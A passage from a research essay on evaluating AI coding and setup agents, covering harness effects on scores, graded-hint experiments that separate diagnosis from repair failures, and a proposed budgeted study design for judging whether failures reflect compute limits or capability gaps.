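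The harness can also favour one of the models. Jin and colleagues took instructions optimised for a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and gave them unchanged to the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. On questions that required combining facts from several passages, the stronger model's score fell from 62.0% to 13.6%. A correct answer still appeared in 74.1% of its responses, compared with 76.8% without the instructions, but the model had filled the answer field with a worksheet that the instructions required. Adding a harness that reported errors and allowed revisions left the score at 12.2%. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't do the task.

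Setup harnesses could have the same problem in a milder form. Li and colleagues tested altered versions of HerAgent only with GPT-5.4, so their ranking of the versions may not hold for other models. The usual practice of crediting a harness with one average gain is also risky. An 18-word instruction to give short answers from the supplied text raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 66.2 points in Jin and colleagues' simplest harness, but by only 2.2 points in one that already enforced the answer format and reported errors.

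In 59.7% of Jin and colleagues' comparisons, no single change they tested turned the failure into a success. Some of those tasks may have needed two changes at once, such as a stronger model and error reports. If so, testing each change separately would make both look useless. This is a good reason to test every model in every harness, even though it costs more.

### Supplying one missing piece

Suppose an agent keeps failing to start DataHub's frontend, and someone tells it that the version of Node is wrong. If it then succeeds within the same budget, it had been failing because it hadn't diagnosed the problem. This is probably the most informative of the five tests, because it can distinguish a failure to find the problem from a failure to fix it.

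The best example comes from software repair. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) built FORECAST, a tool that runs a program's passing and failing tests and records what happens inside the program. It then lists, in order, the conditions that separate the failing runs from the passing ones. The researchers added this list to the bug report and changed nothing else. They tested five repair agents, each with two models, on 300 bugs.

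With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents fixed 48.5% of the bugs without the diagnosis and 70.9% with it. With Qwen3.5, they fixed 31.2% without it and 56.1% with it. The weaker model with the diagnosis did better than the stronger one without it. With the diagnosis, the agents also used 50% to 60% fewer tokens per bug fixed, so the gain didn't come from working longer.

Three features of this experiment would be worth copying in a setup study. The researchers gave some agents an equally plausible but irrelevant diagnosis, taken from a different bug in the same project, and it didn't help. They gave others the real diagnosis in random order, or only its code locations, and most of the gain disappeared. The content of the diagnosis therefore mattered, and extra text or a list of places to look couldn't replace it. They also included an agent that could already run the tests FORECAST uses to derive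 its diagnoses. It gained the most, so access to the tests can't explain the improvement.

But the experiment doesn't show whether the agents lacked the ability to diagnose these bugs or only the budget. With ten times as many tokens, they might have found the causes without the diagnosis. FORECAST also uses compute, a median of 40 minutes of machine time per bug, but none of it goes to running a language model. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a third group of agents with a larger budget and no diagnosis. If that group did as well as the agents given the diagnosis, the diagnosis would have been a way of saving compute.

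A correct diagnosis doesn't always lead to success. *CUADebug* (2026) tested this with agents that operate a computer through its screen, restarting failed runs one step before the decisive mistake and giving the agent a human explanation of what had gone wrong. It reports that the agent corrected the original mistake in about 69% of cases but completed only about 32% of the tasks, often because it made a new serious mistake later. Similarly, when an environment setup has several faults, telling the agent about one of them may not change the final score, even if the agent needed the information. Researchers should therefore check whether the agent fixed that fault as well as whether the whole environment worked.

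The test also works in reverse. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) removed information from bug reports and measured how much worse the agents did. Performance fell most when both the clues about where to look and the suggestions for a fix were removed, even though the report still described the problem and how to reproduce it. For setup, researchers could start with complete installation instructions and remove one fact at a time, such as the version of Node or the name of a system library. That would show which facts agents can work out for themselves and how much effort that takes.

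Any hint also gives the agent a second try, which might have worked without the hint. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) controls for this by comparing its hints with a note that only asks the agent to try again. On Tau2Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, every kind of hint did better than the plain note.

A hint can also give away the solution. One of the agents in Smytzek and colleagues' study normally receives the exact lines that the developer later changed. The researchers replaced these with an automatic ranking of suspicious code, because the exact lines would have revealed the fix. Similarly, if a setup agent receives the command "install Node 16", its success shows little about its own ability.

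Hints of increasing strength would get around this. For DataHub, they might be:

1. Try again.
2. The cause is earlier than the command that failed.
3. Node 17 blocks an old hashing method that the frontend needs.
4. Replace Node 17 with Node 16 and reinstall the frontend's packages.

An agent that needs only the second hint can diagnose the fault but was looking in the wrong place. An agent that needs the third can repair the fault but can't find it. If only the fourth works, the agent can't turn a diagnosis into a repair. Kuang and colleagues' READMEs with planted errors would be a convenient source of such tasks, because each error comes with a description and a known fix.

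Sometimes an agent lacks facts, and neither reasoning nor repetition is a good substitute for them. In Jin and colleagues' study, Qwen3.5-9B answered 5.0% of the short factual questions correctly, 6.3% with notes it had built from its own training questions, and 60.0% when it could request passages from relevant sources. A setup agent that doesn't know which compiler version an old project needs may have the same problem, so a fair test has to give agents access to documentation.

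### A study that could settle the question

A study with 100 repositories, two models, three harnesses and five attempts per combination would combine most of these tests in 3,000 runs. Capping model costs at $9 per run would limit the total to $27,000. That cap is about 30 times what HerAgent cost per task with GPT-5.4. Five attempts at the cap would cost $45, less than the $60 for half an hour of an engineer's time.

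An engineer would first set up each repository on the same kind of machine and with the same access as the agents, and save the commands, to prove that every task is feasible. At half an hour per repository, this would add about $6,000. It would cost more if the sample included research code and projects with several services, which it should because there is so little evidence on them. The researchers would also keep a copy of every package the engineer used, in case one became unavailable during the study.

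The two models should come from the same developer, with one among the strongest available and the other about a year older. Comparing them would show whether time and training have closed gaps that a larger budget could not.

The experiment would compare three harnesses. The first would be a plain loop with a shell and a way to summarise long records. The second would be the same loop with a page of advice describing the working habits HerAgent enforces. The third would be HerAgent or something similar. All three would get the same description of a finished setup, so that no agent would fail because it had to guess the goal. If the page of advice worked as well as HerAgent, people would need to supply only a few paragraphs of text.

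Researchers could test budgets of $1, $3 and $9 in a single $9 run, because the long run contains the shorter ones. At fixed levels of spending, the harness would copy the environment and run the hidden check on the copy, without telling the agent the result. *EdgeBench* measured progress in much the same way. When the agent said it was finished, the harness would prompt it to check its work or try something else, without telling it whether it was right. The run would end at $9, or once the agent had submitted essentially the same environment three times.

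This shortcut works only if an agent spends its first dollar the same way whether its budget is $1 or $9. An agent told it has a large budget might explore more at the start. The researchers could leave the budget out of the instructions and check the results against 100 additional runs with a real $1 limit, which would cost at most $100.

*The other limits.* Agents would have unlimited turns. Each command could run for at least twice as long as the engineer's slowest one, and the machine would have several times the memory the engineer's setup needed. The five attempts would run in random order over the same weeks, so that network problems on one day would not spoil a whole round, as they may have done in Li and colleagues' data.

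### Which results would count for which explanation

The researchers should decide how to interpret the results before they see them. One way is to start with each model's *hard repositories*. A repository is hard for a model if, after spending $1, the plain agent has a working environment in at most two of its five runs. Each hard repository falls into exactly one row of this table.

| Result by $9 per run | What it would count for |
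|---|---|
| The plain agent succeeds in at least three of five runs | Too little compute in each run |
| The plain agent does not, but the same model succeeds in at least three of five runs in another harness | A need for scaffolding without a capability gap |
| No harness reaches three successes, but at least two of the 15 runs succeed | Too few attempts, provided someone can recognise a success |
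| No more than one of the 15 runs succeeds | A possible capability gap |

The compute explanation would be right about a model if most of its hard repositories fell into the first and third rows. The capability explanation would be right only if most fell into the last row. If most fell into the second row, neither explanation would be enough, and human-built scaffolding would mainly help by making better use of abilities the model already has.

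If 40 of the 100 repositories were hard for a model, a share near 50% would be uncertain by about 15 points in either direction. The researchers should therefore say "most" only if the share is above about 65%, and otherwise report a mixture. They should also be careful with individual repositories near the boundaries, since the difference between two successes in one harness and three in another could easily be chance.

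Fifteen runs are also too few to prove a gap on any one repository. A task with a 20% chance of success per run would land in the last row about one time in six. The repositories in that row need a second stage, in which the researchers give the model five attempts at each of the four hint levels. For one model with 15 such repositories, this would take 300 more runs and cost at most $2,700.

The plain request to try again would identify tasks that the model had failed only through bad luck. If the model still failed after that request but succeeded when told the true cause, the researchers could conclude that it had lacked the diagnosis and that $9 a run had not been enough to find it. If it succeeded only when given the engineer's exact commands, it had also been unable to work out the repair. If those commands failed too, the problem would probably be in the machine or the check, and that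 repository should not count as evidence for either explanation.
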